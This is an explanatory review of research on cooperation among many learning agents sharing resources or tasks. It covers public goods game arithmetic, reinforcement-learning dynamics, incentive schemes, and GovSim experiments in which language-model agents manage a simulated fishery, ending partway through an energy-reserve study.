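# Sustaining cooperation among many learning agents that share resources or a common task

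## What many agents face when they share a resource or a task

A group of agents faces a cooperation problem when each member gains by doing something other than what is best for all of them. Economists have studied this problem in fisheries and laboratory games, and biologists in colonies of bacteria. It now also arises among AI systems that act for people, because these systems often use the same services or work on the same task.

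Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (LLM stands for large language model). Many AI assistants, each working for a different user, send requests to the same online service. The service accepts only so many requests a minute, and when too many arrive it throttles them, so everyone waits longer. An assistant can send requests as fast as possible, which helps its own user, or hold back, which leaves room for the others. The assistants are anonymous to one another and have no way to negotiate. They also act too fast for users to approve each request, so users can set only a general policy.

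In game theory, an agent is anything that selects actions according to a strategy. AI developers use the word more narrowly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus the surrounding software that lets it plan, act, observe the outcome and repeat. The assistants above are agents in both senses. A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The conflict at the shared service arises because each assistant has a different principal.

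Agents that share a resource can fail for lack of coordination even when their interests don't conflict. On 15 April 2026, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues started 11 coding agents at once on one API key (*HiveMind*, 2026). Three crashed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each (tokens are the chunks of text that providers meter), although the service had enough capacity to handle all 11 in turn. The researchers estimate that five-second gaps between the agents would have prevented all three crashes. They also report that 72 to 100 per cent of uncoordinated agents failed in groups of ten or more on a simulated server. The 11 real agents all worked for the same people, so nobody had a reason to object to a queue, whereas 11 rival users would each have had a reason to jump it.

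This kind of rivalry already does damage. Willis and colleagues point to crawlers that knocked some small code-hosting sites offline while competing to download training text from them. In data centres, users who hoard the memory of shared processors make everyone else wait in a queue, which *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) calls a "computational tragedy of the commons".

### The public goods game

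In a *social dilemma*, each agent can cooperate, by bearing a cost that benefits the group, or defect, by avoiding that cost. Each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, yet all are worse off if all defect than if all cooperate. The usual model for groups is the *public goods game*. Each of n agents has one unit to keep or contribute. The game multiplies the total contributions by k and splits them equally among all n agents, including those who gave nothing. If m agents contribute, each contributor ends up with km/n, and each defector ends up with km/n + 1 because it kept its unit.

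With four agents and k = 2, the payoffs to any one of them are these:

| Contributors among the other three | It contributes | It defects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

In every row, an agent gets half a unit more by defecting than by contributing. If all four contribute, each gets 2. If one defects, it gets 2.5 and the other three get 1.5 each, so the group's total falls from 8 to 7. If all four defect, each gets 1. The lone defector is *free-riding*, which means taking a share of what the group produces without contributing.

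The half unit comes from the *per-head return*, k/n, which is the amount a contributor gets back from each unit it contributes. Economists call it the marginal per-capita return. Here it is 0.5, so a contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.5. The game is a dilemma only while k lies between 1 and n. Below 1, contributing shrinks the total, so the group is better off if nobody contributes. Above n, a contributor gets back more than it gave, so contributing is in its own interest. A shared service with spare capacity falls below the lower limit, because an assistant that holds back delays its user's work without helping anyone. The dilemma begins only once requests crowd one another out.

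Laboratory experiments with people often use larger endowments. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) gives the traditional settings as four players, 20 tokens each and a factor of 1.6. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone gives everything, and keeps the original 20 if no one gives anything. The paper also points out that players who contribute more earn less than others in their group, although groups that contribute more earn more than other groups. Whether the "successful" agents turn out to be defectors or cooperators therefore depends on whether they are compared within groups or across them.

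### The critical ratio

The per-head return measures the temptation to defect, but it leaves out how much good a contribution does to the others. A contributed unit costs its giver 1 − k/n, and it brings the other n − 1 agents k/n each, or (n − 1)k/n together. Dividing the cost by the benefit gives the *critical ratio*:

q* = (1 − k/n) / ((n − 1)k/n) = (n − k) / (k(n − 1))

For four agents and k = 2, the cost is 0.5, the benefit to the others is 1.5, and q* is 1/3. An agent would contribute if it valued a unit in the others' hands at more than a third of a unit in its own. Agents that don't care about each other would also contribute if an arrangement returned to the giver, in some form, more than a third of what the others gain. q* therefore reappears as a condition on several mechanisms, including repeated play and the tendency of cooperators to meet one another. How q* changes with group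 size depends on how k changes as the group grows.

Biologists reached the same threshold through Hamilton's rule, which holds that a gene for cooperating spreads if c < b × r, where c is the cost to the cooperator, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines r as the probability that a copy of a gene picked from the cooperator is identical by descent to the one at the same place in the recipient. In *Pleiotropy, cooperation, and the social evolution of genetic architecture*, dos Santos, Ghoul and West (2018) applied the rule to bacteria that secrete a useful molecule and share its benefit with the rest of their group. In a group of N cells, the secreting cell's net cost is c − b/N, and the other cells together gain (N − 1)b/N. With c = 1, b = k and N = n, the relatedness that cooperation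 requires is exactly q*. Their derivation assumes that offspring scatter and compete with the whole population. The condition would change where relatives compete mainly with each other.

Two measures from computer science also convert to q*. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) let each agent keep a fraction s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Contributing in the public goods game then pays only if s is below k/n. In the four-agent example, an agent may keep at most half of its reward and must give each of the other three at least a sixth, which is a third of what it keeps. In *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, Apt and Schäfer (2011) instead add a fraction of the whole group's welfare to every player's payoff and find the smallest fraction that makes the best outcome for the group stable. For this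 game the fraction is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1), or 0.5 in the example. Each player then weights every other player's payoff at 0.5 and its own at 1.5, which is again a ratio of one to three.

### Stocks that regrow and tasks in common

A *common-pool resource* is a stock that anyone in the group can draw from, that regrows, and that collapses if the group takes too much. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated a fishery to test how language models manage one. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch as much as they choose, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the stock collapses permanently. If five agents each catch 10 tons from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100, so they can catch the same amount every month indefinitely.

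Suppose each of the five takes 15 tons instead. They leave 25 tons, which grow to 50. The next month they try to take 75 tons again, but there are only 50, so they empty the lake. If they split the last catch evenly, each ends up with a total of 25 tons. If each had taken 10 tons a month, each would have passed that total in the third month and had 120 tons after a year.

An agent that catches an extra ton now gains one ton but leaves the lake two tons short next month. If all five agents then cut their catches equally to let the stock recover, each loses 0.4 tons, so the agent that took the extra ton comes out 0.6 tons ahead. Leaving that ton in the water is thus a contribution to a public good with k = 2 and n = 5, for which q* is 3/8. This equivalence depends on the rule that the stock doubles up to a ceiling, and it does not hold for every commons. For their model of the tragedy of the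 commons, Apt and Schäfer found that no finite fraction of the group's welfare was enough.

The dilemma also weakens over time. Suppose one agent takes 15 tons every month while the other four stay at 10 and never adjust. The stock is 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons at the start of the first four months, and the group empties the lake in the fourth. By then the greedy agent has caught at most 60 tons, which it could have matched in six months by taking 10 a month. Overfishing pays if the others cut back to make room for it, if the agent cares little about later months, or if the others are about to empty the lake anyway, but it does not pay against everything the others might do. The definition that Willis and colleagues used in 2025 allows for this. It requires that the group does better when any one agent cooperates, that all agents prefer universal cooperation to universal defection, and that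 defecting pays against at least one way the others might behave.

The shared service is only partly like the lake. Reid and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose agents share a pool of API credits that resets every day. Each agent uses the credits freely, so the pool runs out early and every agent's work stalls, including that of agents that used few credits. The next morning the pool is full again. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), compute capacity and rate-limited infrastructure can also be lasting stocks, where present use changes what is available later. This would happen if, for instance, a backlog carried over from one day to the next.

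A *common task* is one where someone judges or rewards the group's result as a whole. Suppose four firms use the same software library, and each firm's agent checks part of it. Each firm pays for its own agent's tokens, but every firm benefits from every check, so the situation can be modeled as a public goods game. The danger is that the agents put in too little effort, rather than taking too much as in the lake example.

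If a single owner trains all four agents on the total of their rewards, the conflict of interest disappears, because whatever raises the total raises each agent's reward. But Willis and colleagues note that a team reward makes it hard to trace the result back to any one agent's actions, and some agents may still become "lazy".

### Three meanings of learning

Researchers apply the word "learning" to three processes that run at different speeds and change different things.

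In reinforcement learning, a training program adjusts an agent's parameters so that actions that bring more reward become more likely. An *independent learner* trains only on its own reward and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues trained independent learners in simulated orchards and similar worlds for 9,000 episodes, or 18 million time steps, at each stage.

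An agent can also adapt within a single conversation or game while its parameters stay fixed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven language-model agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game and showed each one its own decisions, reasoning and results from the previous five rounds. The agents could thus react to free-riders without any training between rounds. Ordinary code can adapt in the same way. For their study of hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues asked language models to write strategies as short programs. The programs did not change once written, but each took the history of play as input and could answer defection with defection.

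Replacement changes the population without changing any individual agent. Users drop one model or prompt and adopt another that earned more, a process known as *payoff-biased copying*. In the same study, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and either a "selfish" or a "collective" instruction. In every generation, each user compared results with another user picked at random, and was more likely to copy that user's choice the more it had earned. Reid and colleagues list "adaptation pressures" of this kind among the risks that arise when agents from different organisations interact repeatedly, because they favour agents that extract more, whether or not their principals approve.

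Learning within a game and users' choices between assistants can work against each other. Retaliation from other agents may lead an assistant to take less by the tenth round of a game, but its user may still replace it the next day with a greedier one that earned more elsewhere.

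## Why agents that learn from their own rewards stop cooperating

### One step of learning

An independent learner in a one-round public goods game adjusts only its probability p of contributing. After each round, it compares its reward with the average it has come to expect. If it contributed, it raises p when it earned more than expected and lowers p when it earned less. If it kept its unit, it does the opposite. This method is called policy gradient learning. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the baseline for judging methods that promote cooperation.

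Take four agents with k = 2 that each contribute half the time, so that each expects a reward of 1.5. Training programs usually adjust the log-odds of contributing, ln(p/(1 − p)), because this keeps p between 0 and 1. The adjustment is the surprise (reward minus expectation) times 1 − p after contributing, and the surprise times −p after keeping. With a learning rate of 1, one round changes an agent's log-odds as follows:

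| Contributors among the other three | Change if it contributed | Change if it kept its unit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| 3 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

A single round can teach the learner the wrong lesson. In the bottom row, a contributor earns 2, which is more than it expected, so it becomes more likely to contribute again, although it would have earned 2.5 by keeping its unit. The average change is the same in every row, because the others' contributions add the same amount to the learner's reward whether or not it contributes. In general, the average change is p(1 − p)(k/n − 1). Since k/n − 1 is negative in every public goods dilemma, p falls on average whatever the others do.

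Each agent's step would raise its own expected reward if the other three kept their probability of contributing fixed. But all four take the same step on average, so that probability drops from 0.5 to about 0.47, and each agent's expected reward drops from 1.5 to 1.47.

Training can still appear to produce cooperation when agents explore too little to learn that defecting would bring them a higher reward. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, analysed agents that use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. Two such agents can settle into mostly cooperating in a one-shot dilemma if they start with optimistic estimates and rarely try the action with the lower estimate. When cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's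 by 2, this happens only if the agents act at random less than about 29 per cent of the time.

### When the resource regrows

A shared stock makes the learner's problem harder. In the lake described earlier, an agent that leaves a ton of fish uncaught loses that ton immediately and gets back only 0.4 tons a month later. By then, the other four agents have also changed their catches, so the learner needs many trials to connect the small gain with its own restraint.

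Learners also give less weight to later rewards. The *discount factor* (δ), a number between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to a reward in the next time step relative to the same reward now. With δ = 0.99, an apple that an agent will collect in 100 steps is worth 0.37 of an apple now.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studies a resource that players can fight over but not destroy. In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples on a grid, and each apple reappears after a fixed time. Either agent can fire a beam at the other. Hitting earns no reward in itself, but two hits remove the other agent for a while. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarce or where hits kept the rival away for longer.

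The same researchers also built Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and both earn more if they are both nearby when one catches it. They trained agents with larger and smaller neural networks on the two games. Larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and less in Wolfpack, where hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. So an agent may look cooperative because it hasn't yet learned how to defect, or uncooperative because it hasn't learned how to coordinate.

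In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents can destroy the resource they harvest. Apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that is stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each episode lasts about 1,000 steps. The researchers first trained an agent alone, and it learned to harvest sustainably. An agent that received the whole benefit of its own restraint could therefore learn restraint even though the benefit came later.

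Groups of independent learners went through three phases:

- **Up to about episode 900**, the agents wandered at random at first and then learned to head for dense patches. Apples stayed plentiful. The agents found no use for their beam, which removes another player for 25 steps, and stopped firing it.
- **From about episode 900 to 1,500**, they harvested so efficiently that they used up the stock about halfway through each episode. At the lowest point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting randomly.
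- **After about episode 1,500**, they learned to fire at one another when apples ran short, and later also when apples were more plentiful. The harvest recovered to slightly above its original level.

The recovery came from conflict, because at any moment the beam had put some agents out of action and fewer were harvesting. When the researchers switched the beam off, agents learned to harvest much less sustainably. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could fire the beam. It drove the others from a territory, harvested there without exhausting it, and earned more than they did. With the others excluded, it had the same reason for restraint as the lone agent.

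Harvest and Cleanup, two games from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes and colleagues, 2018), became standard tests. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) describes their rules. In Harvest, apples regrow only if other apples remain nearby, and an agent can give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. Cleanup is a public goods problem. Apples grow in an orchard as long as a river elsewhere on the map is clean, and pollution builds up constantly. An agent earns 1 for each apple and nothing for cleaning, and it can't pick apples while it is at the river.

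Wei and colleagues trained pairs of selfish learners on Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, the pair's total reward rose, peaked and then fell as the agents learned to strip the map of apples. In Cleanup, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other only eating. Selfish learning therefore does not always end with everyone defecting. In a group of two, one cleaner may get back enough apples to make the work worthwhile, but in a large group it would share the apples with many more eaters.

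### Changing the rewards

The simplest repair is to make each agent care about the others' rewards. If an agent adds λ times each other agent's payoff to its own, contributing changes its total by

k/n − 1 + λ(n − 1)k/n

This is zero when λ equals the critical ratio q*, and positive when λ is above it. In the four-agent example, where q* is 1/3, setting λ = 1/2 means that learning increases p, again regardless of what the other agents do.

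Inequity aversion changes rewards in another way. It reduces each agent's reward by α times the average amount by which others are ahead of the agent, plus β times the average amount by which the agent is ahead of others (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026, *Fairness over Equality*). The comparison uses a running total in which older rewards count for less, because agents rarely earn rewards at the same moment.

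Under this rule, whether an agent does better by contributing in a single public goods round depends on what the others do. A defector always ends up one unit ahead of each contributor. If the other three all contribute, defecting earns an extra 0.5 but brings a penalty of β, so contributing is the better choice whenever β is above 0.5. If one of the three defects, the agent's average lead from defecting falls to 2/3, and β must exceed 0.75 even when α is zero. With β = 0.6, a group in which everyone contributes can stay that way, but a single defector makes defecting the better choice for the others.

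The choice of β also explains why Altmann and colleagues' inequity-averse agents failed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, each player gets −1 if both cooperate. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. They set β to 0.05, which lowers the defector's 0 only to −0.15, still far better than −1. Cooperating with a cooperator would be better than defecting only if β were above 1/3.

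Fairness also does little where everyone overuses a resource equally. In Wei and colleagues' Harvest runs, selfish agents earned almost equal rewards while emptying the map. Inequity-averse agents did slightly worse, with 0.43 reward per step against 0.49, while agents that combined fairness with altruism reached 0.72. In the harder version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean fail, selfish agents reached 0.12, inequity-averse agents 0.14, and agents with the combination 0.31. With the combination, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs.

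These gains required a lot of altruism. The researchers searched for settings that worked and chose a weight of 0.3 on an agent's own return and 0.7 on its partner's. At equal returns this corresponds to λ = 2.3, whereas q* is below 1 in any public goods dilemma. The formula for q* applies to a one-round game with known effects, while these agents had to learn over many steps how their actions helped the partner. Wei and colleagues note that others' rewards become noise when an agent's own actions have little effect on them. This would happen more in a large group, where other agents cause most of the variation in those rewards.

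Fairness rules can also encourage defection when agents earn unequally. Demir and colleagues trained ten agents in Harvest, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under inequity aversion, the low earners were penalized so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving. A related rule rewards agents for matching the group's average. Under it, the low earners fired specifically at the high earners, because removing them narrowed the gap. The researchers repaired both rules by measuring each agent's reward against the range of its own past rewards. They also let agents compare themselves with those in view and pass on estimates about the rest. With these changes, harvests lasted longer and the targeted attacks disappeared.

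### Who would install such preferences

Someone who owns all the agents loses nothing by giving them altruistic rewards. In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) assume such a designer. They ranked recorded runs by how well the group withstood disruptions, inferred a reward function from the ranking, and used it to train two agents that shared an apple tree. Combining this reward with the agents' individual rewards reduced the number of collapses.

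Agents with different principals have no such designer. Suppose four users each own one of the agents in the example, and three have set λ to 1/2. The fourth user gets 2 by doing the same and 2.5 by leaving their agent selfish. Users face the original dilemma again when they choose their agents' rewards. They also have to let competitors see what their agents earn, since most of these methods compare rewards across agents. Even Demir and colleagues' local version needs agents to pass on honest estimates.

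### Paying one another to cooperate

Agents could instead keep their own goals and reward others for cooperating. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) introduced LIO, a method in which agents learn a function that rewards others based on what they do, alongside their ordinary behaviour. According to Wei and colleagues, LIO produces a nearly optimal division of labour in social dilemmas.

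In the public goods game, a payment has to cover the 1 − k/n that a contributor loses. With eight agents and k = 2, this is 0.75. Each of the other seven gains only 0.25 from the contribution, so none of them would make the whole payment alone. If they share it equally, each pays about 0.107, or 43 per cent of its gain, which is q* for this game. But an agent that pays nothing still gains its 0.25 if the other six cover the payment. Agents can therefore avoid paying, just as they can avoid contributing, unless something ties their payments together.

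Learned payments also depend on the scale of the rewards. When Altmann and colleagues multiplied or shifted all rewards during training, which leaves the dilemma intact, cooperation under LIO deteriorated in every game except a four-player coin-collecting game. An alternative called MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value, also broke down in most cases, sometimes doing worse than learners with no incentives.

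In DRIVE, agents exchange reward differences instead of fixed amounts of reward. An agent that does at least as well as it expected announces its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the announced one, and both sides adjust their rewards by the difference. If one player in a prisoner's dilemma keeps exploiting the other, the two end up with each other's payoffs, which removes the incentive to exploit. With stable rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in coin collecting with four agents and in Harvest with twelve. DRIVE also maintained its level of cooperation when the rewards changed, apart from brief dips when they shrank almost to zero.

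These adjustments to agents' training signals need not involve money. A principal would have to let other people's agents alter what its own agent learns to pursue. The replies must also be truthful. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies can impose undeserved penalties, and that the group returns to plain selfish learning if everyone stops replying.

### Anticipating how others will learn

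An independent learner ignores how its behaviour changes what others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, by Foerster and colleagues (2018), introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for this effect. Before agent 1 adjusts its parameters, it predicts agent 2's next learning step and chooses its own adjustment to increase the reward it expects after that step. It must therefore calculate how changing its own parameters would alter agent 2's step, which requires second derivatives of agent 2's reward.

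This foresight changes nothing in the one-round public goods game. Agent 2's average step is p(1 − p)(k/n − 1), where p is its own probability of contributing. This step doesn't depend on what agent 1 does, so agent 1 has no influence to exploit. Foresight can help only where agents respond to earlier rounds, because agent 1 can then make contributing profitable for agent 2 by contributing in return.

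Most of the evidence comes from two-player games. Altmann and colleagues compared their method with published scores for LOLA and a successor, POLA, on the prisoner's dilemma and a two-player coin game. They said they didn't rerun LOLA and POLA because of the computation required. In the coin game, POLA agents cooperated more than LOLA and LIO agents but less than agents using DRIVE or MATE.

Predicting how other agents will learn takes much more computation as the group grows. If every agent predicts every other agent's learning step, a group of n makes n(n − 1) predictions per update: 2 for a pair, 132 for twelve agents, and 261,632 for the 512 users that Willis and colleagues simulated. Agents that respond to exactly who contributed last round must also handle 2ⁿ possible outcomes, which is 16 for four agents and 4,096 for twelve. They can reduce this number by tracking only how many agents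 contributed, but then they can't respond to a particular free-rider. Meanwhile, if k stays fixed, each agent's effect on any other agent's reward shrinks as k/n, so each agent has to make more predictions even though it has less influence on the responses it predicts.

Methods like LOLA also need access to the other agents' parameters. Rival companies have little reason to hand these over.

### When valuing the future helps

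Cooperation can become stable without changed rewards or payments if defection damages a future that the agents value. Geng and colleagues worked out when this holds for a public goods game with a prosperous state and a degraded one. The multiplication factor is k_A in the prosperous state and k_B, which is lower, in the degraded state. The group falls into the degraded state with a probability equal to the fraction of defectors, and it recovers only if everyone contributes. Agents see which state they are in. The researchers proved that contributing in both states is stable under reinforcement learning if

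n < k_A + δ(k_A − k_B)

provided that δ(k_A − k_B) is at least 1.

The condition follows from comparing the immediate gain from one defection with the expected later loss. In the prosperous state, a lone defector gains 1 − k_A/n immediately. With probability 1/n, the defection moves the group to the degraded state, where everyone's reward is lower by k_A − k_B from the next round until renewed cooperation restores the prosperous state. Defection is not worthwhile if δ(k_A − k_B)/n exceeds the immediate gain, and rearranging this inequality gives the bound. Requiring δ(k_A − k_B) to be at least 1 ensures that agents also have an incentive to contribute in the degraded state.

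Patience can raise the limit on group size only so far. In their simulations, Geng and colleagues used factors of 2.8 and 1.2 with δ = 0.999, which puts the limit at 4.4 members. Even perfect patience would not stabilise a group of five, because each member's chance of causing the decline is too small. Cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common in larger ones. A larger group could meet the condition only if the benefits of cooperation grew with its size.

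Learners also may not reach cooperation even when it is stable. The simulated agents started out defecting, and random variation in small samples of experience helped them stop. In a separate two-player game with both a cooperative and an uncooperative stable outcome, agents that learned from larger samples kept defecting for longer.

In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents with a higher discount factor defected more readily. The results differ because patient agents favour whichever behaviour is rewarded later. In Gathering, removing a rival takes time now but brings more apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to attack. In Geng and colleagues' model, the delayed reward comes from keeping the shared state healthy.

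Agents can also learn some cooperation in a public goods game whose multiplication factor never changes, if they respond to what their neighbours did. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played in groups of five with its four neighbours. Each agent could see only whether most of its neighbours had cooperated, most had defected, or the two were tied. Cooperation appeared once the multiplication factor passed about 3.29. When agents copied more successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, the threshold was about 4.59. Letting Q-learners sit out for a small fixed income lowered their threshold to 2.02.

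Just above 3.29, cooperators were few and scattered. They survived because Q-learners whose neighbours mostly defected sometimes contributed to avoid ending up in a neighbourhood with no cooperators. They did this only if they changed their estimates slowly and gave weight to later rewards. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report the same two requirements for a pair of agents in the prisoner's dilemma. They also note that most studies of Q-learning in public goods games let agents see only their own last action, so the agents cannot respond to what the rest of the group does.

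## How language-model agents manage a shared resource

The learners described so far found out by trial and error that a stock can run out. Language-model agents can read this in their instructions and talk to one another before it happens. Their parameters don't change during a run, so a group's success depends on what its agents understand at the start and what they see and say along the way.

### GovSim

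GovSim is the simulation for which Piatti and colleagues designed the lake described earlier. Five copies of one model share the lake for twelve months. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how much to take, and all five take their catches at the same time.
2. The simulation announces what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's limit.

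All agents receive the same instructions, which explain the rules without encouraging either restraint or greed. Nothing forces them to keep agreements they make in the discussion. The researchers ran each model five times in each of three settings that share the same arithmetic: the fishery, a shared pasture, and a river that the agents' factories pollute.

The *survival rate* is the share of runs in which the stock lasts all twelve months. These were the results in 2024:

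| Model | Survival rate | Average months survived | Average total per agent (maximum 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 6.7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Eight other models | 0% | 1.0–1.8 | 20.0–24.0 |

Most of the models in the last row used up the stock in the first month. Five agents that divide a full lake get 20 units each and nothing afterwards. Newer models have long since surpassed all of these, so the scores don't show what current agents would do.

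The models did better in the fishery than in the other two settings. Piatti and colleagues suggest this is because the fishery has only one quantity to track, whereas the pasture has both sheep and grass.

### What discussion adds

The agents can't talk until after the first catch, so discussion can't help a group that empties the lake in the first month. The researchers tested the effect of discussion on the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent. Overuse by these agents was 22 per cent higher without discussion.

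In most conversations, the agents agreed on a catch limit that the stock could sustain. About 54 per cent of what they said was negotiation, 45 per cent was information, and 1 per cent was excuses or attempts to punish someone. GPT-4-turbo assigned these labels. One of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 72 per cent of them, so the figures are approximate.

Such agreements are vulnerable to an agent that disregards them. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a newcomer joined that had been instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and the average total per agent fell from 66 units to 35. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch when it arrived, then less after the others talked to it.

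### What if everyone did that?

Piatti and colleagues also borrowed universalization from moral philosophy, the idea that people should judge an action by what would happen if everyone did it. They added a statement to each agent's memory that the stock would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. On average, the stock then lasted four months longer and each agent collected 29 more units.

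This sentence raises a moral question and also includes the sustainable amount. The simulation calculates that amount from the current stock, so the agents no longer have to.

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery with and without the sentence. They ran each version three times per model and added some models that the original study had not tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. These are some of the average survival times:

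| Model | Months without the sentence | Months with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| Llama 3 (8B and 70B) | 2 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4o's catches suggest that the number in the sentence mattered. Without the sentence, its agents kept the lake from running out of fish, but each caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons. With it, each caught 116. These agents learned from the sentence that they could safely take more, whereas GPT-4o-mini's agents responded to it by taking less.

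Every agent in these runs received the sentence. If agents had different principals, each principal would have to include it, and some might leave it out or use a weaker model. Curvo and colleagues tested the effect of weaker models by mixing GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agents, none of which received the sentence. When one GPT-4o-mini agent fished with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it cut its catch after the first discussion, and the fish stock lasted all twelve months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents, the stock lasted in only one run in three. With three or four, it usually collapsed in the first month.

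Adding one GPT-4o-mini agent to four GPT-4-turbo agents was enough to ruin the group, which lasted 3.7 months on average. An agreement made after overfishing can still set the limit too high. In one conversation from the mixed groups, a DeepSeek-V3 agent responds to a 20-ton catch by proposing that everyone take 10 tons from then on. That limit is right for a full lake. But if one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the other four take 10 each, the remaining 40 tons grow only to 80, and the group can then sustain just 8 tons each. If each agent takes 10 instead, the lake starts the third month with 60 tons and the fourth with 20, and is emptied that month. Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents sometimes reduced their catches further to avoid such a collapse.

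### Telling agents how they relate to one another

Another way to influence a group is to tell its agents what they think of each other. Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, did this in GovSim with four newer models. They scored the relationship between two agents as +1 or −1 on one of three qualities: how favourably the agents regard each other, how much they believe each other's statements, or how they respond to each other's proposals. Every agent saw all the scores.

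The researchers rated each group on a scale that gives most weight to how long the stock lasts and how rarely agents overuse it. Groups of three with all-positive relationships clearly outscored those with all-negative ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and quality. For GPT-4.1, the gap was more than 80 points on a 100-point scale. Both exceptions involved Qwen-3-32B, whose results varied too much between runs to show a clear direction.

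Telling agents that they had positive relationships didn't always raise their scores compared with telling them nothing about their relationships. In groups of five, GPT-4.1 scored about the same either way. Llama 3.3 70B improved in several set-ups, while GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B did better in some and worse in others. Even telling agents that they were neutral towards each other lowered the score in 11 of the 12 three-agent comparisons.

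For groups of five agents, Shen and colleagues also tried prompts that described relationships for only four pairs, arranged as a chain, a star with one agent at the centre, or a branching tree. All five agents still took part in the same discussion. When Llama agents were positively disposed to each other's proposals, the score rose by 41 points with the chain, 27 with the star and 0.3 with the tree. Across all models and qualities, however, the chain produced both large gains and large losses. Each condition had only five runs, and the researchers calculated uncertainty ranges only for the three-agent groups, so the results give no general reason to prefer one network.

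### An energy reserve without discussion

*Draining the Energy Commons* tested agents that share an energy reserve but can't communicate with each other. Each group consisted of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3. Each agent manages electricity for one user, who has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare each day and needs 10 kWh each night. The agent can store the surplus in its own battery, give some to the shared reserve, switch off part of its demand, or request energy from the reserve. If the reserve can't supply enough, the agent has to draw from the public grid.

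Each agent is instructed to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The prompt includes a warning that heavy use can reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. Agents see the reserve's level and condition but not what any other agent gave or took.

The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts half full. When it contains S kWh, it regrows by

rS(1 − S/60)

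per round, where r is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is fastest at half full and stops when the reserve is empty. After using their own surpluses, the four agents together still need 11 kWh a round. The researchers varied r so that the fastest regrowth was 13.75, 11, 10 or 9.17 kWh.

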